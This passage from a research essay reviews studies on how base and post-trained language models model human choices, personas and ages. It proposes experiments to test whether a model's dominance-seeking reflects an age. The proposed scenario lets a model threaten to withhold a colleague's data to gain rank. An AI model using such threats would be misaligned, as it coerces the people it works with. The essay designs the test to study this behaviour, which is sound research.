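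Base models fitted people's choices better than the post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The difference averaged a small 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The post-trained models' less varied answers do not fully explain the result, because their most likely answers also matched people's choices less well than expected if only the variety had changed.

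Binz and colleagues then added what they knew about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and any psychiatric diagnosis. This barely changed the fit, by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The result was the same in developmental experiments, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

This is a problem for the mixture account, under which a speaker's age should improve the model's predictions. But an adult's age would barely improve even a perfect model's predictions in tasks where age makes little difference. A participant's earlier choices in the same session may also be more informative than age. These explanations are less convincing for experiments that include children, whose behaviour often differs clearly from adults'. The models may have learned how the average 10-year-old differs from the average adult and still be unable to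 use this to predict what a particular 10-year-old will do.

Post-training does not have to make a model less human-like. Researchers created Centaur by further training a model on people's choices in psychology experiments. This training also improved its predictions of choices by 0.28 standard deviations in tasks it had not seen.

### Personas after major life events

Several theories attribute the decline in offending to events such as starting work or having a child. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such events change a persona in the same way they change people. Eleven models each played 100 imaginary people with different personalities. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire, read about an event in its life, such as a marriage or a promotion, wrote a reflection on it, and filled in the questionnaire again.

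People tend to become more conscientious after starting work. In the typical model, 58 per cent of the personas did the same, while 7 per cent became less conscientious. After retirement, people tend to become less conscientious, but 64 per cent of the personas became more so and 7 per cent less. Every model got the direction of this change wrong. A model that continued the diary of the imaginary man born in 1956 past his retirement might therefore make him more diligent when he would be likely to become less so.

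The changes were also unrealistic in other ways. Only 11 to 16 per cent were about as large as the average change in people, and the personas reacted much more alike than people do. The personas' traits changed about as often whether or not the event clearly affects those traits in people. The models seem to have learned that a big event changes a person, but they seem to have learned much less about how it does so.

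People also change over years, while the personas answered within one conversation. Wang and colleagues gave personas practical decisions as well as questionnaires, and changes in their questionnaire answers barely correlated with changes in their decisions (0.003 to 0.105 in eight models). A persona whose answers became more conscientious after a promotion did not necessarily make more conscientious decisions.

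### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar gap in models that were not assigned a persona. They gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and several behavioural tasks, including a card game in which turning over more cards increases both the gains and the risk of a large loss. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from people, which is about the rate expected by chance.

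Telling the models to be highly self-controlled raised their scores on a self-control questionnaire but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over. But *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that, in a game about competing AI developers, changing the prompted persona from the least to the most willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, scores on a risk test taken beforehand were almost uncorrelated with unsafe moves (−0.015).

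The results probably differ because describing a persona as willing to take risks nearly specifies the model's move, whereas self-control has no obvious meaning in a card game. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore treats the persona as an instruction rather than as evidence of a stable preference. Telling a model to act like a 20-year-old could work the same way if the model associates youth with recklessness, because the age would then be an indirect instruction to be reckless.

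Han and colleagues also compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In self-reports, the post-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. As people age, agreeableness tends to rise, while neuroticism and openness tend to fall. Post-training therefore made the models look older on two traits and younger on openness. This fits the idea that an assistant has no typical age, although the evidence comes only from questionnaires and fairly small models.

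### What a prompt cannot show

Two models could portray people of different ages identically but behave differently when the prompt gives no age. For example, both might take a risky option 60 per cent of the time when told to be 20, and 20 per cent of the time when told to be 70. With no age in the prompt, one might behave like its 20-year-old and the other like its 70-year-old. Any experiment that states an age would give the same results for both, even though they would behave very differently when a user asked them to manage some money.

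Stating an age in the prompt tests only what the model has learned about speakers of that age. When no age is stated, the model's behaviour also depends on which speakers the context makes likely.

Leaving out the age doesn't completely solve the problem, because the question itself can imply an age. A brokerage questionnaire, for example, implies an adult with savings. If a disposition belongs to the model, it should appear across many such contexts, wordings and languages, and in the model's actions as well as its descriptions of itself.

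### A test of dominance-seeking by age

None of these experiments measured whether a model's pursuit of dominance or prestige depends on age. A suitable test would present ordinary tasks in which the model can also gain rank. For example, the model might share a project with a colleague who wants a different schedule. It could threaten to hold back data the colleague needs, offer to run a training session that would make others look up to it, or accept the schedule. The project should succeed equally well in each case, so that the goal of finishing it gives the model no reason to prefer the threat.

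People aged 18 to 80 would have to face the same decisions, because there are no data on how human choices like these change with age. About 780 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 with age, but tracing the shape of the age curve would take several thousand. The scenarios should be new, since a model may have been trained on the questions and published results of a well-known survey.

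The experimenters would then give the same decisions to a base model and to the assistant made from it, in four versions.

| Version | What the prompt contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No age | Only the decision | The model's default behaviour |
| Stated age | One description, with only the age changed | What the model has learned about people of that age |
| Age clue | Slang or a childhood television programme | Whether the context brings out the dispositions of an age group |
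| Other clue | A hobby or accent unrelated to age | Whether any added detail changes the choices |

The clues must not name the disposition. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) warns that a persona such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person" ties a model's behaviour to the label. General personality descriptions avoid this, but in the same study they produced a narrower range of risk-taking and changed how the model learned from experience. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses personality descriptions without any words about risk, but one includes "assertive", which would reveal the answer in a test of dominance. A television programme is a safer clue, provided a separate check shows that the base model can guess the speaker's age from it.

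To find out whether the default behaviour matches an age, the experimenters could compare several measures at once. Let *m*ₖ be the model's average on measure *k* and *h*ₖ(*t*) the average of people aged *t*, both in human standard deviations. The distance between the model and that age is

D(*t*) = √ Σ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ(*t*))²

where the sum runs over all the measures. Suppose that people average 0.2 for risk, 0.2 for dominance and 0 for prestige at age 20, and −0.2, −0.2 and 0 at age 70. At 45 they average 0, 0 and 0.1. A model that scores −1.0, −1.2 and 0.8 is closest to the 70-year-olds, at a distance of 1.5. But the 20-year-olds and the 70-year-olds are only 0.6 apart, so the model is unlike people of any of these ages. Reporting only the closest age would hide this.

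If a model has a typical age, its choices should be close to those of one age group in many contexts, whatever the age clues. If it has a mixture of ages, the clues should shift its choices, and one coercive choice should make another more likely. A model with no age would be far from every age group or match different ages on different measures.

The assistant may never choose the threat, whatever its supposed age, because its developer trained it not to threaten people. That result would reflect the training and wouldn't show whether age affects the assistant's choices. The experimenters would then need to offer milder choices, such as whether to give up control over other people's work once the reason for that control has passed. The base model is useful here because it has not had this training.

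Training models on text by writers of different ages would give more direct evidence than any prompt. Researchers could train one copy of a small base model on extra text by 25-year-olds and another on text by 65-year-olds, on the same topics and from the same year, then test both with no age in the prompt. If the first copy chose threats more often, as younger people do, it would have picked up some of the behaviour typical of its writers' age. If both copies portrayed young and old people differently but made the same choices by default, they would have learned about ageing without adopting the behaviour of their writers' age group. The two groups of writers would also belong to different generations, so researchers should train another pair of copies on text by people born in 1960, one on text written in 1985 and the other on text written in 2025.
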